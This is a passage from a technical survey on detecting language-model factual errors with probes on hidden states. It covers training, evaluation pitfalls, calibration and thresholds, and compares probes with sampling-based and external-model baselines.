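String matching marks "I don't know" as an error because it doesn't contain the reference answer, even though it is neither true nor false. A probe can recognize refusals easily from their wording. Suppose refusals make up a fifth of the answers marked wrong, and the probe ranks them all at the top but can't tell the remaining errors from right answers. Its AUROC is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the gain over the chance level of 0.5 comes entirely from detecting refusals, which any user can see. For questions without a source text, it is better to leave refusals out or report them separately.

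When a model answers questions about a source text, a refusal can be the right answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues included some questions that the passage doesn't answer, and for those they labeled a refusal 0 and an invented answer 1. When the passage does contain the answer, the same refusal gets a 1 under their matching rules. The probe can no longer predict the label from the wording alone, so it has to rely on something about the passage and question too.

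### Splitting the data

Researchers fit the probe on a training set, use a validation set to make choices such as which layer to read, and keep a test set for the final score. If the data contain several answers to each question, a random split will put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, which can badly inflate the score. For example, if a model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, a probe that only memorized each question's label would score perfectly on the test set but be useless on new questions.

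The data should be split by question, so that all answers to one question are in either the training set or the test set. When several questions concern the same passage, the split should be by passage. The strictest split holds out a whole topic.

### Logistic regression and one training step

Some of the numbers in a hidden state vary far more than others. Most researchers therefore standardize each one first:

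z = (h − m) / s

where m and s are its mean and standard deviation over the training set. Computing them on all the data would let information from the test set into training. Below, h stands for the standardized vector.

The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), the probability that the answer is wrong. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that give a low average *cross-entropy*. For one answer with error label y, the cross-entropy is

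L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms in the loss is nonzero when y is 0 or 1. A wrong answer that gets p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gets p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

Take a hidden state of three numbers, h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.5), from a wrong answer, so y = 1. The current weights are w = (0.9, −0.7, 0.2) and b = −0.3. The total is

0.9 × 1.2 + (−0.7) × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.16

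which gives p = 0.76 and a loss of −ln 0.76, or about 0.27.

To reduce the loss, the software needs its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each weight. For logistic regression this is simply the error in the prediction times the input:

∂L/∂w = (p − y) h and ∂L/∂b = p − y

Here p − y is −0.24, so the gradient is (−0.29, 0.10, −0.12) for the weights and −0.24 for the constant. The software multiplies the gradient by a chosen step size and subtracts the result from the weights and the constant. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become (1.04, −0.75, 0.26) and the constant becomes −0.18. For this answer, the total rises to 1.50 and p rises to 0.82, so the loss falls to 0.20.

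If someone had wrongly marked this answer as right, the same formula would give a p − y of 0.76, and the step would be about three times as large and in the opposite direction.

In practice, the software repeats these steps over the whole training set and adds an L2 penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …), to the average loss. The penalty adds λw to the gradient, which pulls every weight toward zero, so a weight stays large only if that lowers the loss on the data enough. The penalty is one reason to standardize the classifier's inputs. Otherwise, an input that varies a hundred times less than another needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty would suppress it merely because of its scale.

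### Overfitting

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can almost always classify 4,097 or fewer training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that the probe can detect errors. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss also has no minimum, because once every example is classified correctly, doubling all the weights pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss.

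Salehmohamed and colleagues would have picked the worst of their five probes if they had chosen by AUROC on the pool of data that included the training examples. Their simplest probe, a small neural network that takes the average of all the hidden states, scored 0.95 on that pool but 0.74 on 5,000 separate examples. A larger probe scored 0.90 on the pool and 0.86 on the separate examples.

The strength of the penalty affects the classifier's performance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested two settings on the instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC rose from 0.935 to 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times stronger than the default in scikit-learn, a common software library. Reducing the hidden states to three dimensions first worked better than logistic regression on the full vector with 200 examples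 or fewer, but worse with 500 or more.

CH-Wang and colleagues use no penalty. They stop training once the validation score has not improved for ten passes through the data, which also keeps the weights from growing too large.

### Choosing the layer without flattering the result

Reporting the best test-set score across all layers overstates how well the probe works. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent random error of about 0.02, the best score would be about 0.04 too high. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real overestimate is smaller but not zero.

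With enough data, a separate validation set solves this. With less, researchers use *nested cross-validation*:

1. Divide the questions into five parts and set one aside as the test part.
2. Divide the other four parts again, and use these inner divisions to train and score a probe on each layer.
3. Train a new probe on all four parts at the winning layer, and score it once on the test part.
4. Repeat with each of the five parts as the test part, and average the five scores.

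The selected layer may differ from round to round, so the average score estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. With five rounds, five inner divisions per round and a 32-layer model, the procedure fits 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 small classifiers, plus five final ones.

Lee and colleagues ran a version with three inner splits and found that their simpler procedure had overstated AUROC by at most 0.01. They also averaged the predictions of probes on the five best layers, chosen using only the training data. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer picked in hindsight and 0.941 for always using the middle layer.

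### Azaria and Mitchell's recipe

Azaria and Mitchell's method, the first to be widely copied, used supplied statements and a small neural network. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled sentence templates from tables. For example, a true sentence gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and the false version takes the number from another row, such as 34. For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true statements and their opposites, and the researchers dropped 48 that either of two annotators questioned.

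The classifier has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero, and a final sigmoid unit gives the probability. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers as input, the classifier has about 1.09 million parameters. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on about 5,000 sentences, with only five passes through the data, and didn't tune it. Unlike logistic regression, such a network can learn different weights from different starting values, so they trained it three times and averaged the accuracies.

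The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, to prevent it from learning facts or phrasings particular to one topic. Half the sentences were true. Of the five layers tried in each model, the best average accuracy was 0.71 for OPT 6.7B, at layer 20, and 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, at layer 16. With Llama, accuracy ranged from 0.69 on chemical elements to 0.92 on cities.

Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and got almost the same averages. When they replaced the random false statements with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true statements, the original classifier's accuracy on Llama at layer 16 fell to 0.74. They also trained and tested the same network on the models' own answers to trivia questions, and accuracy averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 for both models at every layer.

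That last result is lower than most, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. The model answered each question ten times, and only questions it got right about half the time were kept. Every question therefore had both right and wrong answers, so a classifier couldn't gain anything by recognizing hard questions. Most tests on a model's own answers don't rule out that advantage.

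A shifted threshold can also make a classifier trained on supplied answers seem worse at judging the model's own answers than it is. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on their supplied sentences and tested them on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Servedio and colleagues list the original results as an AUROC of 0.76 at layer 28 but an accuracy of only 0.64. The best threshold for the probability of error was about 0.12, so at the usual 0.5 the classifier missed many false sentences. Choosing the threshold on other generated sentences raised accuracy to 0.71. F1 also depends on the threshold, so a shifted threshold may account for some of the loss that CH-Wang and colleagues measured.

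### Linear and nonlinear probes

Many later probes are more elaborate than Azaria and Mitchell's. Lee and colleagues asked whether the added complexity is necessary. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three datasets that supply right and wrong answers in pairs. One dataset has questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other two consist of conversations. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token.

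The simplest probe tested uses only the difference between the class means. It averages the hidden states of the wrong answers, subtracts the average for the right answers, and scores a new answer by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. The table shows average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.834 |
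| The same direction plus four others | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Linear probe after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Logistic regression can outperform a mean-difference probe because it can cancel noise. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is higher for wrong answers but also varies with the topic, while the second varies only with the topic. The class means differ only in the first number, so the mean-difference probe gives the second no weight. Logistic regression can subtract the second from the first to remove the variation due to topic.

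The figure of 0.499 follows almost automatically from removing the direction, which makes the two class means equal in the training data. Every weighted sum of the hidden-state values then has the same average for right and wrong answers, so the best logistic regression sets all its weights to zero. The result shows that a linear probe depends on a difference in means, which is true of any data. It can't show whether a nonlinear probe would find something in what remains.

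The comparison with the neural network is better evidence on that question. The network's AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalized logistic regression in all nine combinations. Azaria and Mitchell's larger network averaged 0.919 on the same data, below the linear probe. Lee and colleagues also built a dozen more complex alternatives, and none of those they could score on this task got above 0.89. These alternatives were simplified versions built to test particular ideas, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well the published methods work in their intended settings.

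Lee and colleagues conclude that complex probes often overfit to noise instead of finding structure that a linear probe misses, and that logistic regression with a suitable penalty does at least as well on this task. But they also report 0.950 for unpenalized logistic regression in an appendix, so it is uncertain how much the penalty helps. The splits may also separate answers to the same question, since giving the folds equal shares of right and wrong answers doesn't by itself keep those answers together. The misconceptions dataset has about five answers per question, and some of them are close paraphrases.

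Other studies report large gains from complex probes, but they usually also change the probe's input. In an experiment by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the best probe had a test-set AUROC of 0.86 and the simplest 0.74. The best probe processes the hidden states from all 32 layers and up to 96 tokens separately, while the simplest receives only their average. The researchers didn't test a regularized linear probe on one well-chosen token, so the gain may come from better access to the hidden states rather than from a nonlinear classifier.

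CH-Wang and colleagues extended the linear probe slightly with attention pooling, which applies logistic regression to a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states. The probe learns a vector q in addition to the regression weights, and the weight of token j's hidden state h_j in the average is proportional to exp(q · h_j). Training therefore determines which tokens count most. For marking the erroneous words within a response, attention pooling improved F1 over a single-token linear probe by at most 0.02.

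Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired answers supplied to the model, because a direction computed from such pairs failed on the model's own answers in a pilot test. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answered 817 questions from the misconceptions dataset and got 370 wrong. On paired answers from that dataset, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-difference direction from the pairs had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly worse than guessing, and was almost at right angles to the direction computed from those answers. A linear probe trained on the model's own answers might still work well, but it would need different weights.

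### Targets other than right and wrong

A single error label can misrepresent how likely the model is to get a question wrong. If a model gives the correct answer, "Hartford", seven times out of ten, its most probable answer is right and the label is 0, but a user who gets a random sample will see an error 30 percent of the time. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten answers per question and use the share of wrong ones, here 0.3, as the *soft target*. The cross-entropy formula works unchanged with y = 0.3 and is lowest when the probe's output is also 0.3. They prove that this share is the most precise unbiased estimate of the error rate that the samples allow, but with ten samples and a true rate of 0.3, it is still typically off by about 0.14.

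Replacing 0-or-1 labels with soft targets raised average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.78 on one question set, from 0.71 to 0.73 on a second and from 0.62 to 0.65 on a third. These scores are for predictions made before the model answered, using attention pooling over the tokens of the question, on five models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For two models on the third set, the scores with and without soft targets are identical to four digits, which is odd for separately trained probes.

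Soft targets gave no consistent gain when the probe was applied after the model had answered. This makes sense because the soft target is the same for every answer to a question. If the target is 0.3, the answers "Hartford" and "New Haven" are both labeled 30 percent wrong, so a probe can't learn from the target to tell them apart.

Kossen and colleagues train their probe without reference answers. It predicts semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. For each training question, they generate one answer by always taking the most probable token and save a hidden state from it. They then compute the entropy from ten more sampled answers. To divide the entropies into high and low, they choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances from each group's mean. For entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61 and 2.30, a threshold between 0.50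 and 1.61 gives a sum of 0.37, while moving it one place up gives about 1.5 and one place down about 1.7. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the saved hidden state whether the entropy is high.

Sampling is then needed only for training, since the finished probe needs just one answer, or only the question if it reads the last prompt token. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should also be easier to learn than correctness, because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts and on labels that may be wrong. Their probes performed worse than computing the entropy from fresh samples each time. Both methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently, because those answers have low entropy and the probe is trained to treat them as safe.

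## How well probes detect errors on questions like those they were trained on

The easiest test for a probe uses new questions from the same source as its training questions. On these, probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters usually reach an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.95, and sometimes almost 1. How meaningful these scores are depends on who wrote the answers and how well simpler methods do on the same data.

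### Supplied answers

Some of the highest scores come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, which tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on four datasets of up to 400 items each. The models were quantized, meaning each weight took up 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so the whole experiment ran on one consumer graphics card.

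TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question in HaluEval-QA comes with a passage of background knowledge, and FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The fourth set has simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. All the answers were supplied, and about half were wrong.

The study compared a linear probe with two kinds of measure that need no training. The sampling measures score how much five or ten new answers to the prompt differ, either in text or in hidden states. Attention entropy measures how widely the last answer token spreads its attention over the text before it. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three models, using the better sampling measure for each model.

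| Dataset | Linear probe | Best sampling measure | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.506–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.467–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.502–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.502–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

A small neural network scored within 0.01 of the linear probe in all 12 combinations, much as Lee and colleagues found with similar models.

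The comparison with sampling is unfair, as the study notes, because the sampling measures never see the supplied answer. A right and a wrong answer to the same prompt therefore get the same sampling score, apart from chance, so the AUROC has to be close to 0.5. The result doesn't show how well sampling detects a model's own errors.

Attention entropy did well only on HaluEval-QA, where it worked best in the first layer. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. However, each vector entering the first layer represents a single token, so attention there can match words but can't use the meaning of a sentence. A difference in length or final punctuation between right and wrong answers could produce the same result and also contribute to the probe's score of 0.998.

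The scores are also less precise than the three decimals they are reported to. The test set was a fifth of 400 items, or about 80, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The study apparently picked each probe's layer by its test score, which raises the result slightly. The simple statements come from only 78 facts, and the study apparently didn't keep all statements about a fact in the same split, so a probe could have been trained on some of the facts it was tested on.

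### The model's own short answers

A fairer comparison uses answers the target model generated. Orgad and colleagues compared their probe at the exact answer token with two simpler methods applied to the same part of the answer. The first takes the lowest *logit* (the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability) among the exact answer tokens. The second, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct. The table shows AUROC for the instruction-tuned models.

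| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe performs best in every comparison, but its margin varies widely. For Llama 3 on trivia questions, it gains only 0.04 over a score based on the model's output probabilities. On WinoBias, a test of pronoun resolution, the gain is at least 0.30. The model may be just as confident when a stereotype leads it to choose the wrong person as when it chooses the right one, which would make its output probabilities nearly useless for detecting errors on this test.

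Some of the probe's lead comes from training, because it learns from labeled answers to the same kind of question, while the other two methods get no examples. On WinoBias, P(True) scored 0.40 for Mistral. Reversing its scores would give 0.60, and a handful of labeled answers would be enough to show that they should be reversed.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

A single score is of little use for an answer that runs to several paragraphs and mixes true and false claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. The researchers focused on invented entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, because it is clear which tokens make up an entity.

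Models wrote detailed answers to thousands of prompts about general topics, famous people, scientific literature and court cases. To label the answers, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Entities with either of the last two marks counted as errors.

The marked stretch is often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The training loss therefore has two parts:

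L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

CE is the cross-entropy. The first sum runs over all tokens i, with weight wᵢ equal to 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second sum runs over entities s and uses only the highest token score in each. It is small when at least one token in each invented entity scores high and all tokens in genuine entities score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from the first sum to the second. In testing, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

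The main experiments used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The training data consisted of about 25,000 labeled answers from five models. LongFact is the set of long answers. The table gives AUROC for entities, and for TriviaQA the only entity is the answer itself.

| Method | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
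| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen tokens low probabilities, and token entropy is high when it spread probability over many possible next tokens. On long answers, the linear probe beat all three uncertainty measures by at least 0.09. On trivia with the smaller model, token entropy, which needs no training, did better than the linear probe.

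The probe in the last row was trained together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable changes to the model's weight matrices. Its higher score therefore comes from a modified model rather than a frozen one. The adapters also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues penalized any difference between its output probabilities and those of the original. With the penalty at half the total loss, the 8-billion-parameter model kept an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers, and its outputs changed very little.

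Label errors make all of these figures less certain. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84 percent of them. In a second test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

If the labels on the models' answers were randomly wrong at the rates found in the second test, even a detector that perfectly separated genuine from invented entities would score at most about 0.82 against them, whatever the share of invented entities. The probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, so either the labeling worked better on the models' answers than on the Wikipedia passages, or the probes learned to predict some of the labeling mistakes. The second is plausible because an entity counts as an error when the search finds too little evidence, which is more likely for obscure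 facts.

Focusing on entities also leaves out many errors. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the person and the city are real, and only the relation between them is false. The labeling sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't target these errors.

### Repeated mistakes and unknown facts

A model makes some errors more consistently than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to recognize each pattern from the hidden state of a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

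These figures measure how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from all the others, not how well it detects errors. They do suggest that uncertainty is easier to detect in the hidden states than a mistake the model makes consistently. If so, the errors that sampling methods miss may also be among the harder ones for a probe to detect.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested probes on facts that were in a model's training data and on facts that could not have been. They used OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the unseen facts, they wrote multiple-choice questions about events after the models' release. Linear probes scored between 71 and 85 out of 100 on seen facts and between 49 and 70 on unseen ones. A score near 50 suggests that a probe does little better than guessing.

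The gap is probably larger than it would be for unseen facts in general, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions that all three models had failed in each of 11 attempts without answer choices. One should still expect a drop, because when a model has no information about an event, its right answers are lucky guesses, and the hidden states behind a lucky guess need not differ from those behind an unlucky one.

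### Ranking right and wrong answers to the same question

Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and the model gets 10 percent of them wrong, while the other half are hard and it gets 90 percent wrong. A detector that recognizes only whether a question is hard will have an AUROC of 0.90. But it will score a right and a wrong answer to the same question equally.

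Gekhman and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing only answers to the same question. For a question q and a scoring method S, they define the model's knowledge as

K(q) = (pairs in which S ranks the right answer higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K resembles AUROC, but it's computed separately for each question and then averaged, and ties count as failures. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

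Under this definition, a model's knowledge depends on the scoring method, and Gekhman and colleagues compare two kinds of method. *External* methods, such as the probability of the answer or P(True), use only the model's output probabilities. *Internal* methods may also use its hidden states. If an internal method gives a significantly higher K than every external one, they say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

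Researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about manufacturers, record labels, authors and people's spouses. Each model generated 1,000 random answers per question plus its most probable one. The reference answer was missing for 64 percent of questions, so the researchers added it. A language model then judged which answers were right.

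The internal method was a linear probe, trained mostly on questions that the model's most probable answer got right. For each of these, the training data also included a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Because every question had both a right and a wrong answer, recognizing hard questions could not help the probe in training either.

One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores with Gemma. A higher score means an answer is more likely to be right.

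| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. P(True) gets five of them right, fails two and ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group".

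The probe had a higher average K than any external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so asking these models whether an answer was correct revealed more of their knowledge than measuring their probability of generating it.

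For 56 percent of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced the reference answer.

### Whether the probe learned the facts itself

Gekhman and colleagues rule out the possibility that the knowledge is in the probe instead of the model. If the probe's training data included the maker of the Volvo B58, a high score for "Volvo Buses" would show only that the probe had memorized the answer. Their definition therefore doesn't allow a scoring method to be fitted on the fact being tested, and they removed overlaps between the training and test questions. A linear probe with a few thousand weights also has little room to store facts about unrelated products and people.

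Even with the shared questions removed, the probe could learn patterns other than correctness from the data. Some record labels and manufacturers are the right answer to many questions, so a probe could learn to favor common ones. The training pairs also contain the model's most probable answer and a randomly sampled one, which could teach the probe to prefer probable answers. That preference can't explain the result on the 9 percent of questions where the reference answer was too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples, because a probe that relied on probability would rank that answer low.

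A bigger problem is that the probe was trained but the external methods were not. Some of the 40 percent gap may reflect what the probe learned about this kind of task from its roughly 2,000 training questions. A comparison with an external method fitted on the same questions would better test whether the hidden states contain information that the output lacks. The experiment gives good evidence that hidden states can be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but weaker evidence about how much of the information needed to do this is missing from the output probabilities.

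Ye and colleagues report a similar gap for rare facts in OLMo 2, with a probe score of 84 and an accuracy of 54 percent. But the two numbers measure different things, since a probe can detect that an answer is wrong even when the hidden state does not contain the right one.

### Choosing among sampled answers

If a probe can rank answers to the same question, a system could sample several answers and return the one the probe ranks highest. Orgad and colleagues tried this with 30 answers per question from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Accuracy improved on trivia, WinoBias and mathematics compared with always taking the most probable token. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of trivia questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear favorite. Accuracy hardly changed where the model was already mostly right.

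Those large gains apply to groups of questions the researchers formed using the correct answers. A deployed system wouldn't know which group a question belonged to, so the average over all questions is more informative. Gekhman and colleagues give that average for their own questions, with 1,000 samples and three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
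| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable complete answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improves accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary generation and by 1.4 over the most probable complete answer. These gains are small for 1,000 samples and compared with the 40 percent gap in K. K takes every pair of answers into account, while accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer, so a probe can order most of the list well and still put a wrong answer first.

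The last row shows that the samples contained a right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, so the probe picked a right answer for only about half of those questions. Adding the reference answer raises accuracy by 8.3 points, but a real system wouldn't have that answer to add.

### From scores to flags

Users of a probe have to choose a threshold score above which they flag an answer. One common way is to decide what share of correct answers they can accept flagging, say 10 percent, and set the threshold at the score that 10 percent of the correct answers in a validation set exceed.

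If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a probe that flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones will flag 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Only 47 percent of those 170 flags are correct. The 830 unflagged answers include 20 errors, an error rate of 2.4 percent, compared with 10 percent among all answers.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, even when the probe's AUROC and threshold stay the same.

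| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

In most experiments, a third to a half of the answers are wrong, so the results can make a detector look more useful than it would be on a model that rarely makes mistakes. *Grounding Probes* found weaker results for its method where errors were rare.

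Obeso and colleagues report that, on long answers, the linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model catches 65 percent of invented entities when it flags 10 percent of genuine ones, and that the version with adapters catches 72 percent. If a tenth of the entities were invented, about 42 percent of the linear probe's flags would be correct. At that rate of false flags, an answer with 50 genuine entities and no errors would get five on average, and users might soon start to ignore the flags.

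### Calibration

A probe is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30 percent of the answers it scores at 0.3 are wrong. A probe can rank answers well without being calibrated. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all six answers correctly but gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.54 probability of being wrong and "Volvo" 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every answer, including the two correct ones.

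The study of quantized models has a similar case. For Llama on the simple statements, the linear probe's AUROC rounds to 1.00, so some threshold would separate the classes almost perfectly. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the probe's accuracy was only 0.933, or about five mistakes in 80 answers.

A change in the error rate also upsets calibration. If half the training answers were wrong but only a tenth are wrong in use, the scores will be too high. When only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed, and not what each kind looks like, there is a simple correction. One adds to the logistic regression's total

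ln(r′ / (1 − r′)) − ln(r / (1 − r))

where r is the error rate in training and r′ the rate in use. Here this is ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.5), or −2.20. An answer that scored 0.80 had a total of 1.39, which becomes −0.81, and its corrected probability of being wrong is 0.31.

The assumption behind this correction often fails. When developers improve a model so that it makes fewer errors, the remaining errors are likely to differ from the old ones, and the hidden states will have changed too. It is then safer to label a few hundred recent answers and refit the conversion from totals to probabilities, or to retrain the probe.

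### Costs and use in practice

If a probe's scores are calibrated, costs determine the threshold for checking an answer. Suppose a check costs c and always finds an error if there is one, and a missed error costs m. Checking then lowers the expected cost when the probability of error exceeds c/m. If a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $20, the threshold is 0.05.

Whether a probe is worth using depends on how much an error costs compared with a check. Suppose each check costs $1 and each uncaught error costs $20. For the 1,000 answers with 100 errors, checking none would cost $2,000 and checking all of them would cost $1,000. Checking only the 170 answers the probe flags would cost $570, made up of $170 for the checks and $400 for the 20 missed errors. But if an uncaught error cost only $2, checking the flagged answers would cost $210, slightly more than the $200 cost of checking none.

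A system can withhold flagged answers instead of checking them. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using their probe with adapters. When any token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and returned a reply such as "I don't know". Without the probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but a threshold low enough to reduce errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

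Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes aren't yet reliable enough for production use. None of these studies reports results from a system in public use, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a probe's flags would be right on real users' questions.

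## Does the vector have to come from the model that gave the answer?

Almost every probe described so far is a self-probe. A different language model can also process the same question, with or without the answer, and its hidden states may reflect much of the same information, such as how obscure the topic is or whether the answer is plausible. The case for self-probes depends on whether the target model's own states contain useful information that the other model's states lack.

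### How much the question's text gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, ran questions through sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. They trained a small neural network on sBERT's vectors to predict whether the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. sBERT is a useful baseline because it is too small to store many facts, so its vectors mostly reflect the topic and form of the question. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on Llama's own hidden states at the point where its answer begins.

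On Mintaka, a set of questions about subjects such as films, sports and history, AUROC was 0.67 with sBERT and 0.77 with Llama's hidden states. On ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, it was 0.83 with sBERT and 0.89 with the hidden states.

The question's text can predict errors for several reasons. Llama answered 73 percent of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly but only 40 percent of its questions with numeric answers. Some ParaRel prompts have several right answers but only one reference. For the prompt about Daniel Bernoulli's field, the reference is "physics", so "mathematics" counts as an error. A classifier with no information about the target model can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong. When Seo and colleagues tested on ParaRel topics absent from the training data, AUROC fell to 0.58 with sBERT and 0.70 with Llama's states.

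In this work, the target model's own states beat sBERT by 0.04 to 0.16 on the original data, across four datasets and two sizes of Llama. These figures don't support the claim Ashuach and colleagues cite the work for, that external models predict correctness about as well as a model's own representations. But the lead doesn't show that Llama's states contain anything specific to Llama, because any large model's states may encode that a film is obscure, while sBERT's may not. A fair test needs an external model similar in size to Llama.

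### A peer model as reader

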